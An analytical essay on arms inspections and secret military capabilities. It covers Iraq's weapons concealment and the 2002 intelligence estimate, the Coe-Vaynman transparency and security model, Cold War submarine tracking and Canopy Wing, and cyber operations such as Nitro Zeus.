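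Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes in 2003. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), uses them to reconstruct what Iraq did. On the advice of his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, Saddam declared only what the inspectors already knew about. In 1991 he had most of the remaining weapons and many of the records secretly destroyed. He expected the inspections to end quickly, and feared that admitting to more would give the United States a reason to attack or to prolong the sanctions. At a laboratory that had developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, workers stripped the building to its frame and removed the topsoil so that inspectors would find no trace of uranium.

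The plan removed the weapons along with the evidence that Iraq had removed them, so the government could not account for its former weapons when it later wanted to prove that it had disarmed.

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to the inspectors. Saddam did not know how much Kamil would reveal, so he ordered officials to release what they had been hiding. They packed documents, microfiches and computer disks into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Western governments took the boxes as proof that Iraq confessed only when caught. After the 2003 war, the CIA concluded that this had been a real attempt to disclose the material while saving face, and that Iraq had stopped most of its concealment in 1995.

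Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that Iraq found it so hard to recover from its early lies because further admissions and further denials both made the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions. Saddam also had trouble controlling his officials, who went on acting as if they had something to hide after he had ordered them to cooperate, according to a Belfer Center seminar summary also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*.

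UNSCOM responded to the new documents by investigating how Iraq had hidden them, which led its inspectors to Saddam's palaces and security services. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

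### The estimate of October 2002

After the inspectors left, American intelligence had few sources inside Iraq. Its October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate nevertheless concluded that Iraq's weapons programmes were continuing. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found otherwise.

| Programme | October 2002 estimate | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
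| Nuclear | Rebuilding, with a weapon probable by the end of the decade | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Has weapons and mobile factories | No stocks and no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Producing again, with up to 500 tonnes probably in stock | No substantial stocks and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Missiles | Some exceed the UN range limit | Correct |

The main evidence for the nuclear judgement was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, but they had the same dimensions and metal as tubes in artillery rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. Nearly all the information about mobile biological factories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

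The Robb-Silberman commission criticised analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until they in effect required proof that it had no weapons. It did not blame them for the initial suspicion, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors. But some analysts treated evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things, which the commission thought made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

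It was a mistake to treat a failed search as evidence that Iraq had hidden weapons, however good Iraq was at hiding them. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that a search would find them half the time if they exist. If the search finds nothing, the chance should fall to 67%. If the analyst thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that a search would find them only one time in 20, the chance should still fall, but only to 79%. It was therefore reasonable for people who had been fooled before to learn little from a failed search.

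Analysts did not always assume the worst. In October 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, but admitted they did not know whether it had started. Because six years had passed since the Gulf War, a worst-case planner could use this estimate to conclude that Iraq was almost finished, though it was equally reasonable to conclude that Iraq had not begun.

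The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so this finding only partly addresses the charge that the government misused it. The commission did find that intelligence leaders had failed to tell Secretary of State Colin Powell about serious doubts over Curveball before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations.

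The CIA's own review added the criticism that analysts had failed to see events as "a paranoid dictatorship" would, according to the National Security Archive, which published the review. The analysts had asked why an innocent government would obstruct inspectors, but had not thought enough about what else a dictator might want to hide.

### Did Saddam want Iran to think he was armed?

After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had been bluffing, keeping others unsure about his weapons to discourage an attack by Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988.

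*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small state that can refuse inspections so that a more powerful rival cannot tell whether it is armed. An unarmed state that refuses inspections looks the same as an armed one that does, so it gains some protection without paying for a weapons programme and has less reason to start one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbour would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and lose 80 by attacking an armed one. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that Iraq is armed is below 20%, so an unarmed Iraq can deter it by keeping its estimate above that. But the United States might attack because it fears the weapons. If it would lose 30 by going to war and 100 by leaving an armed Iraq alone, it will attack when it puts the chance above 30%. Bluffing therefore protects Iraq only if the neighbour's estimate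 stays above 20% and the American estimate stays below 30%. If both enemies make the same estimate, it has to stay between those two figures, and a leader would need to be very confident of controlling it to try the bluff.

The Iraq Survey Group's findings provide some support for the idea. Duelfer (2004), in *Regime Strategic Intent*, reported that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. According to the Arms Control Association, Duelfer, who led the group, told Congress that Saddam believed chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat in the 1980s. This explains why he wanted weapons in the future, but does not show that he obstructed inspectors to pretend he already had them.

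The captured recordings are evidence against the claim that Saddam was bluffing. Pauly found nothing new in them to support it, but did find a great deal of discussion about how to get the sanctions lifted. Shortly before the inspectors left in 1998, Saddam worried that his colleagues might suspect him of keeping weapons, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Iraq also kept denying in public that it had such weapons, which would have undermined a bluff. The recordings do not cover every conversation, and Saddam may have welcomed Iran's doubts without discussing them, but creating those doubts is unlikely to have been his main aim.

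Saddam gave the FBI a slightly different explanation in 2004, after his capture. He said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He thought the inspectors would have shown Iran where an attack would do the most damage. Saddam had reason to present himself as a defender of his country, so his account may not be reliable. If it is true, he was trying to protect real secrets, such as where his forces were weak, and did not need anyone to believe Iraq had weapons that it did not have.

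### How much can a state afford to show?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this problem. They ask why rivals spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both better off. The usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat, cannot fully explain this, because a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look wherever they like. If inspections had no other effect, some agreement would always be possible, even if a cheater could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. The other side would learn of the cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement.

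Inspections are hard to agree on because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles can also show how to bomb it. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency and security requirements.

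In the model, one state may arm and the other may inspect it. In each period they divide something worth 1, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to spend *k* on an attempt to build a weapon, which succeeds with probability λ. The second state learns of a success immediately and detects a failed attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. It can reward restraint with a better share, or it can start a war or an arms race.

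The transparency requirement is that the first state must lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W_n* − *V_p*) − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states together gain from the agreement over what they would get if it collapsed. *W_n* is what a newly armed state would get from a conflict, and *V_p* is what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it. The left side is the largest reward the agreement can offer, multiplied by the chance of detecting cheating.

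The security requirement is that the agreement must be worth enough to satisfy both states' best alternatives to it:

1 + δ*W_o* − *k* + δ[λ*W_n* + (1 − λ)*V_c*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*W_o* is what the inspecting state would get from a war fought using what its inspectors had learned. The bracket is what the other state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and tried to arm, where *V_c* is that state's value if the attempt failed. The right side is the total value of permanent peace.

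Suppose δ is 0.9, so that permanent peace is worth 10. A war now would give the inspecting state 5 and its rival 2, and destroy the other 3. A newly armed rival would get 8 from a conflict. Trying to arm reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 and works 30% of the time. Under the first condition, an agreement without inspectors then requires a detection rate of at least 38%. If satellites and spies would catch only 20% of attempts, such an agreement is impossible.

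Suppose that inspectors would raise detection to 60%, but that what they learned would change the values of war from 5 and 2 to 6 and 1. Both conditions would hold, so the states could agree. If the inspectors learned enough to change the values to 7 and 0, the left side of the second condition would be 10.62, which is more than 10, so no agreement would be possible. Even inspections that detected every attempt to cheat would not help, because the inspecting state would have too much to gain by attacking.

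The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and on what else the inspectors would see. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and often civilian, so inspectors can check them without learning many military secrets. Turning the material into a bomb takes less space and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Biological and AI laboratories are hard cases for the same reason. A secretive dictatorship also has more to lose from any inspection than a country whose newspapers already report on its army.

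### Testing the theory

Coe and Vaynman compare Iraq with several earlier negotiations.

| Negotiation | Detection without inspectors | Danger from inspections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1920s and 1930s | Good | Inspections unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
| Aircraft and armies, same period | Poor | Severe | No agreement |
| Freeze on nuclear forces, 1964 | Poor | Severe | No agreement |
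| SALT I, 1972 | Good for launchers | Inspections unnecessary | Limits without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Poor | Severe | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Poor | Mild | Ban with inspections |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Poor | Severe | War |

Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so foreign spies and newspapers could track them. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military models. France wanted inspections, but the British Admiralty objected that they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little that promise was worth.

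The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles are better evidence, because the weapons and countries stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. These missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. In the second round it proposed regular access to a single production site. A sensor there would detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

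But Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A leader who already wanted an agreement would have had good reason to conclude this. The theory would be easier to test if researchers could measure the danger of inspections separately from what governments said while negotiating. Coe and Vaynman point out that their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the cases are important but not that the trade-off caused that much of the spending.

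In Iraq, the sites that could best prove compliance were often the most dangerous for Saddam to open. The Special Security Organisation both hid weapons and protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. The Intercept (2015) argued that this history gave Iran a legitimate reason to refuse "anywhere, anytime" inspections.

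The theory explains the confrontations of the later 1990s better than it explains their origins. In 1991, before inspectors took much interest in his palaces, Saddam hid his past programmes because he expected punishment for admitting to them. Pauly argues that Iraq's main problem throughout was that it did not believe the United States would ever lift the sanctions. A government that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to cooperate, even if inspections carry no risk. Pauly finds that the danger to Saddam's rule mattered more from the late 1990s, when Washington had openly adopted regime change as its aim.

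The model also leaves out much of what went wrong on the American side. It assumes that monitoring can miss a weapons programme but never report one that does not exist, whereas the United States went to war over a false positive. Coe and Vaynman say that a small chance of false alarms would not change their results, but by 2002 the chance was not small. The model also assumes that each side knows how much inspections would endanger the other, but Coe and Vaynman report that American officials mostly did not understand this about Iraq and took Saddam's resistance as proof that he had weapons.

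Coe and Vaynman probably go too far in concluding that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. President Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. Saddam let inspectors return that November, and they found missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range but no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003.

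Whether better inspections could have prevented the war depends on why the United States fought it. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Inspections could have addressed only the first concern. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who belong to the first group, argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States wanted to stop a suspected nuclear programme before it changed the balance of power.

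Debs and Monteiro also doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had no such programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did prove it, at modest cost. But the group worked in an occupied country, where the leaders were in prison and the United States held the state's archives. No government could have given inspectors that much access and remained in power.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case for Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts that states will not agree to limit a weapon they cannot monitor. States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Coe and Vaynman could answer that they count an agreement as successful only if nobody arms, so this one failed as their theory would expect. The United States was willing to sign because it had already decided that it did not need the weapons, whatever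 Moscow did. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, partly because visits might expose its biological defence work and its companies' trade secrets. The convention still has no routine inspections.

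## Submarine tracking and Canopy Wing: when to reveal a secret capability

Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons left. During the Cold War, the United States had secret military capabilities, including some of its best, that were hard to prove to the Soviet Union without losing them. A clandestine capability is one that works only, or much better, while the rival does not know about it. A tank still fires after the enemy has read its specifications, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may be useless once the enemy finds the flaw. Access to a rival's computer networks is a modern example, because the rival can end it with a software update.

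Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare a secret military capability to the weapon in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks the Soviet Union. The Soviets have kept the weapon secret, so it cannot deter anyone who does not know about it. If a state announced a secret capability without proof, a rival could dismiss the claim as a boast, but a demonstration would help the rival's engineers design a countermeasure.

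### Two conditions for revealing a secret

Most scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. If so, these capabilities add to the private information that, in Fearon's account, leads rivals to expect too much from war. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states sometimes do better by revealing them. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it after losing it and doubts that the rival can counter it effectively.

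An example with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a state puts the chance of war at 10%, and would lose 700 in a war if its secret capability works and 1,000 if it does not. If it keeps the secret, its expected loss is 70. Revealing the capability would impress the rival enough to cut the chance of war to 8%. If the rival can repair the weakness the capability exploits before a war, the expected loss rises to 80, so the state should keep the secret. If the rival cannot repair it in time, the expected loss falls to 56. If the rival can repair it but the state has another method almost as good, which would limit its loss in a war to 750, the expected loss falls to 60.

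Peacetime is usually the best time to reveal a capability, as Long explained in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, a state will use what it has. If it reveals a capability in a crisis, the rival can back down, repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later, though a two-year delay matters a great deal if the alternative is nuclear war. During a long peacetime competition, a disclosure can influence what the rival builds. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, gives more attention to crises, in which a state may reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

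Green and Long draw their cases from American policy towards the Soviet Union.

| Capability | American choice | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking missile submarines, 1960s | Concealed | Unique warning of war, and Moscow could make its submarines quieter |
| Tracking missile submarines, 1980s | Partly revealed | Moscow would struggle to build quiet submarines |
| Intercepting air defence radio, 1983 | Revealed | Not unique, and expensive for Moscow to counter |
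| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | Effect revealed, method disguised | Deception delayed countermeasures |
| Canopy Wing, 1980s | Concealed | Valuable in war, and easy for Moscow to counter |

The radio intercepts concerned Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in September 1983. The Reagan administration published recordings of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The Soviets could have changed their codes and procedures in response, but this would have been costly, and Green and Long think the air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul.

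The United States let Moscow learn that stealth aircraft worked, but apparently fed it false details about how they avoided radar. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting them. The deception may explain this, but stealth aircraft are hard to detect even for engineers who understand them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also includes a case study of the Homing Overlay tests, which show that a government may try to advertise a success it has not had.

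*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, David Allison and Stephen Herzog, is about how technology spreads from the state that developed it to others. A rival that learns what is possible may copy a capability as well as counter it. The theory partly answers this objection, because a country whose industry is too weak to counter a technology will often be too weak to copy it. But a third country with better engineers might learn from the same disclosure, and neither of the two conditions covers that case.

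States can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could prove it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical details of the missile and its sensors. Holmes adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail when its owner needs it. Secrecy can also confuse a state's own planners. Even in classified American war games, some secret programmes appear only as what one participant called "magic pixie dust", which players have to trust will work.

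The evidence for the theory is unavoidably biased because historians can study only secrets that have been leaked or declassified. A capability that was both irreplaceable and easy to counter should be among the least likely to come to light, so the theory is hardest to test in the cases where it is most likely to be right.

### Listening for Soviet submarines

Missile submarines are a secure second-strike force only while they stay hidden. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the United States could often find Soviet ones. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Long and Green, describes how it did so.

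Most Soviet missile submarines were based in the west of the country, and their missiles had too short a range to reach the United States from there, so they had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which took advantage of how sound travels in the deep ocean. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Because sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, they can stay in that layer for hundreds of miles and remain clear enough to identify.

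SOSUS gave aircraft and quiet American attack submarines an approximate area to search. An attack submarine could then follow a Soviet submarine, sometimes for the Soviet vessel's whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing. The arrival of the Soviet Yankee-class missile submarines had made this work more urgent. *Cold War Submarines*, a history by Polmar and Moore, describes hunting missile submarines as a major role of the American attack fleet.

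The Navy guarded the secret closely because it thought that the movements of these submarines would give unusually good warning of a Soviet attack, and that the Soviets could easily make them harder to find. Many civilian experts still believed that submarines were almost invulnerable. In 1983 the physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail an entire fleet for long, partly because the other side would develop countermeasures. He underestimated what the Navy had already done, but was right to expect countermeasures.

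### What Walker told Moscow

From the late 1960s John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union details of American submarine operations, war plans, communications and SOSUS. Moscow used this and other intelligence to change its naval war plans, according to a magazine article reproduced by the Submarine Force Museum. The public did not know of the leak, and the Navy took years to understand what had happened. American planners were therefore relying on an advantage that Moscow had already begun to reduce.

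During the 1970s the Soviets introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The submarines no longer had to pass the American listening posts in the Atlantic. They could patrol in "bastions", areas close to home that Soviet ships, aircraft and other submarines defended. Some of these waters were also too shallow for SOSUS to detect the submarines from a great distance.

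Long attributes the change largely to Walker, but Walker probably only reinforced a decision made for other reasons. The first Delta entered service in 1972, about five years after Walker began spying, and a new submarine and missile take many years to design. In 1962 American naval intelligence had already found it odd that the Soviets were concentrating their anti-submarine forces near their own coast. Holmes cites better Western tracking, longer-range missiles and an old Soviet preference for defence. Walker's information would have shown Soviet leaders how urgently they needed the protection.

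The Americans did not understand the new patrols at first. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, explain that American admirals expected the Soviet navy to fight for control of the Atlantic shipping routes, as they would have done in its place. Some civilian analysts argued from Soviet military writings and exercises that the navy's main task was to protect its missile submarines. Senior officers did not accept this until the late 1970s, when the United States intercepted high-level Soviet communications and recruited sources close to the Soviet leadership. In November 1981 the US intelligence agencies agreed that attacking shipping was a secondary Soviet mission.

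American analysts could watch where Soviet ships went, but they misread what the ships were for. Once they corrected the mistake, the Soviet navy looked more defensive, and the US Navy learned where to apply pressure.

### Showing the Soviets the mountain

In the 1980s the US Navy prepared to hunt Soviet missile submarines inside their bastions. It used ships that towed long lines of microphones, sensors that it could lay quickly near Soviet waters, and attack submarines that waited for Delta-class submarines to leave port. The United States had also allegedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed, learning the timing and tactics of patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the Navy could identify individual submarines and know "exactly where they were", in port or at sea.

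Jeremiah's recollection supports the claim that the United States had recovered much of its advantage, but it does not show how many submarines the Navy could have sunk in a war. An official estimate from 1985 reportedly suggested that both superpowers still needed a technological breakthrough to locate missile submarines at sea. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the estimate left out the Navy's most secret successes or Jeremiah remembered those successes as more complete than they were.

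This time Navy leaders told Congress that they could threaten Soviet missile submarines. They disclosed this because they no longer thought Moscow could easily make the submarines quiet. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial power and convince them that it was too high to climb. Long considers the disclosures fairly effective.

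The testimony's effect is hard to separate from what Moscow already knew. Walker's spy ring operated until his arrest in 1985. The Center for Naval Analyses paper *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) also concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect American attacks on Soviet missile submarines. The testimony may have discouraged Moscow from trying to compete in the open ocean, but it cannot explain why the missile submarines stayed near home, because the Soviets had adopted the bastions before the Navy began to advertise its renewed ability to enter them.

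The disclosures also carried a danger that Green and Long's two conditions don't cover. The Soviets intended to hold their missile submarines in reserve during a conventional war, to retaliate if it became nuclear or to strengthen their position in peace talks. CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, an interview with a former naval officer, describes a disagreement about how Moscow would react if the Americans began sinking these submarines. Supporters thought Moscow would see the nuclear balance turning against it and try to end the war, while critics feared it would "use them rather than lose them".

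The critics had the better argument on crisis stability. A capability that a rival cannot counter is ideal to reveal by Green and Long's standards, but it can also give the rival a reason to fire early. Peacetime disclosure did at least give Soviet leaders time to strengthen the bastions. They would have had fewer choices if they had discovered during a war that their reserve was vulnerable.

### Team B and the missing detector

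American officials also worried that the Soviets could find American submarines. In 1976 the CIA's director allowed a group of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, to write an alternative to the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), the group's report, acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had.

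The Soviets were studying ways to detect submarines without listening for them, such as measuring magnetic changes or looking for the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water. According to the official estimates, this research was extensive and American knowledge of it had large gaps. Even so, the estimates in 1975 gave the Soviets little chance of finding and tracking American missile submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years.

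Team B reasoned that Moscow urgently wanted to neutralise these submarines, had worked on the problem since the late 1950s, and had committed heavily to non-acoustic research in the mid-1960s. It also thought the Soviets knew they were behind in listening technology, which gave them more reason to try something else. Given this effort, it found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" hard to understand. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems, and called it illogical to predict that they would have no success.

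A simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. The size of the programme was good evidence that Moscow wanted a detector, but a government may also spend heavily for years because a problem is too hard to solve. The lack of any sighting, like the failed searches in Iraq, should have made Team B somewhat less confident that a detector existed.

Team B was right that the agencies knew too little to rule out a Soviet breakthrough, and a planner could reasonably have paid for research into countermeasures. But Team B treated that possibility as a conclusion the evidence supported. According to Ford and Rosenberg, Western missile submarines were essentially immune to Soviet attack in the early 1980s, so the suspicion of a Soviet detector was almost certainly a false positive.

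Team B complained more broadly that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal commentary, called the charge that the agencies consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but accepted that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking. The Navy's mistake about the bastions supports this criticism. But better knowledge of Soviet thinking revealed a more defensive plan than the admirals had expected, whereas Team B assumed it would reveal a more aggressive one.

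Non-acoustic detection still looks unpromising fifty years later. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) finds that only one of the technologies people expect to expose submarines, AI processing of underwater sound, can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

### Canopy Wing

Submarines and missiles that survive an attack can retaliate only if someone can order them to fire. Canopy Wing was an American electronic warfare project meant to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled strategic nuclear weapons. In the 1980s an American soldier sold documents about it to East Germany.

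*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* summarises a 2014 article about the project by the intelligence historian Benjamin Fischer. American eavesdroppers had found a weakness that would have let the United States stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The discovery led to a larger effort to find other weaknesses in Soviet and Warsaw Pact communications. The Americans also recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers and could have used the recordings in a war to send pilots false instructions.

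A working system of this kind would have been extremely valuable in a first strike, because it could have delayed or prevented retaliation by weapons the strike had missed. It would have had little value as a public threat, because the Soviets could have repaired the fault once they knew of it. Green and Long therefore regard concealment as the obvious choice.

According to Fischer's title, the plan gave the East Germans "goose bumps". Their intelligence service had reason to take it seriously, since one of its main tasks was to warn Moscow of a surprise attack. Between 1981 and 1989 it worked with the KGB on Project RYaN, a search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer explain in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the project was part of the Soviet response to a feared "decapitation" strike on the leadership. Documents describing a way to silence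 the high command would have closely matched that fear.

Moscow apparently repaired the weakness, and Green and Long suggest that it may have done so for its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The evidence is thin because East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed most of its archive as the state collapsed. Historians of its operations therefore rely partly on the memories of former officers, who had an interest in presenting their spying as a service to peace. Green and Long write that the United States "allegedly" developed the project. The project's existence and general purpose are more credible than any claim about how well it would have worked or exactly what the Soviets changed.

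The most dangerous period was probably between the Soviet discovery of the weakness and its repair. Soviet leaders had no reason to fire early because of a weakness they did not know about, but once they learned of it, they had to fear that waiting in a crisis would leave them unable to give orders. Like a suspected hidden weapon, this fear raised the expected harm from being struck first and so lowered the threshold for striking. Repairing the fault would raise the threshold again.

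The repair also made an American first strike less attractive, because the Soviets could again expect to retaliate. If the repair worked, the spying removed a weakness that had endangered both sides. Soviet officers still had reason for suspicion, because they now knew that the Americans were looking for more faults of the same kind and could not be sure their own side had found them all.

The improvement depended partly on Washington learning of it. An American president who did not know about the leak might still have believed that the United States could cut off Soviet retaliation, and therefore taken greater risks in a crisis. Moscow could have corrected that belief only by revealing that it had read the plans, which would have endangered its source.

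## Cyber operations: Nitro Zeus and Volt Typhoon

Canopy Wing depended on a flaw in Soviet equipment that the Soviets could repair once they knew about it. Most serious cyber operations also depend on flaws like this. These operations give a rival even less to observe, because hackers can rehearse indoors on a copy of the target's equipment instead of at a test range.

Cyber attackers do much of their preparation inside the rival's own networks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham 2020) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which states develop mostly on their own territory. Attackers studied the networks of Ukrainian power companies for a long time before they caused a blackout in 2015. Stuxnet, the code that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, also relied on months or years of spying, and would have been useless against North Korea's centrifuges.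 Attacks that need little preparation tend to do little damage, as when Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012.

A government may therefore see nothing of a rival's cyber programme for years, then find part of it on its own computers. It can then close the hole and end the rival's access. It can also end that access by accident. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a published debate about cyber conflict, Rebecca Slayton points out that a target may change its system at any moment and unknowingly make the attacker's method obsolete. Green and Long's theory clearly favours concealing access that is so easy to lose.

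### The cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan extends Jervis's security dilemma to hacking. He argues that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack in wartime has to break in beforehand. A state that only wants to protect itself also has a reason to break in, because it can learn what its rival's hackers are planning. A victim that finds an intruder cannot be sure whether the intruder is preparing for a possible attack or only trying to defend itself.

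The US National Security Agency (NSA) used hacking defensively against a group of Chinese hackers it called Byzantine Candor. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which Buchanan describes, the NSA got into five of the computers the group worked from, learned whom the hackers planned to target, and copied their new tools. This helped the NSA block them. A Chinese officer who discovered the operation would have had no way of knowing that its purpose was to defend American networks.

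Even a truthful explanation would not have settled the matter, because an intruder can change its purpose without changing anything the victim can see. The access that lets a spy copy files may also let the spy delete them, and some evidence suggests that the 2015 attack in Ukraine began as espionage. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, explains that turning surveillance into attack may take a single key press.

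Governments have misread intrusions before. In 1998, intruders broke into US military networks while tension with Iraq was high, and senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to cripple American forces. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The officials were wrong about the culprit and the purpose, but they learned this before anyone used force.

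Slayton objects that Buchanan's definition is too narrow, since states rarely break into networks just to protect their own. China has stolen trade secrets for profit, and the United States and Israel attacked Natanz to delay an Iranian bomb. She adds that rivalry between states is not the only source of the alarm, because cyber commands and security companies gain money and authority from public fear of hackers. Both points are sound, but neither helps a victim decide what an intruder wants. The choice of target sometimes helps, and Buchanan and Cunningham accept that an intruder in the computers that run a power station is more likely to be preparing an attack than one in a foreign ministry's email.

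### Nitro Zeus

In February 2016 the New York Times revealed an American plan, code-named Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. The plan was for use if talks over Iran's nuclear programme failed and war followed (Mazzetti and Sanger, 2016, *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*). White House officials had thought there was a good chance that Israel would bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States in.

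At its height, the planning involved thousands of people and cost tens of millions of dollars. The NSA was responsible for getting into Iranian networks, where the Americans placed implants (hidden programs that could monitor a system or help attack it). US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, would have carried out the attack. American intelligence agencies also had a separate, narrower plan to destroy the electronics at Fordo, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, with a computer worm.

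The evidence that Nitro Zeus existed is good but unofficial. Current and former participants described it in interviews for the documentary *Zero Days*, and the newspaper confirmed the outlines in its own interviews, though some of the same people may have spoken to both. The White House, the Pentagon and the office of the director of national intelligence declined to comment. It is much less certain how well the attack would have worked, because the planners admitted that they had only a rough idea of how Iran's networks were connected. They also warned that the attack could seriously harm civilians, since a power grid is harder to restart than to shut down.

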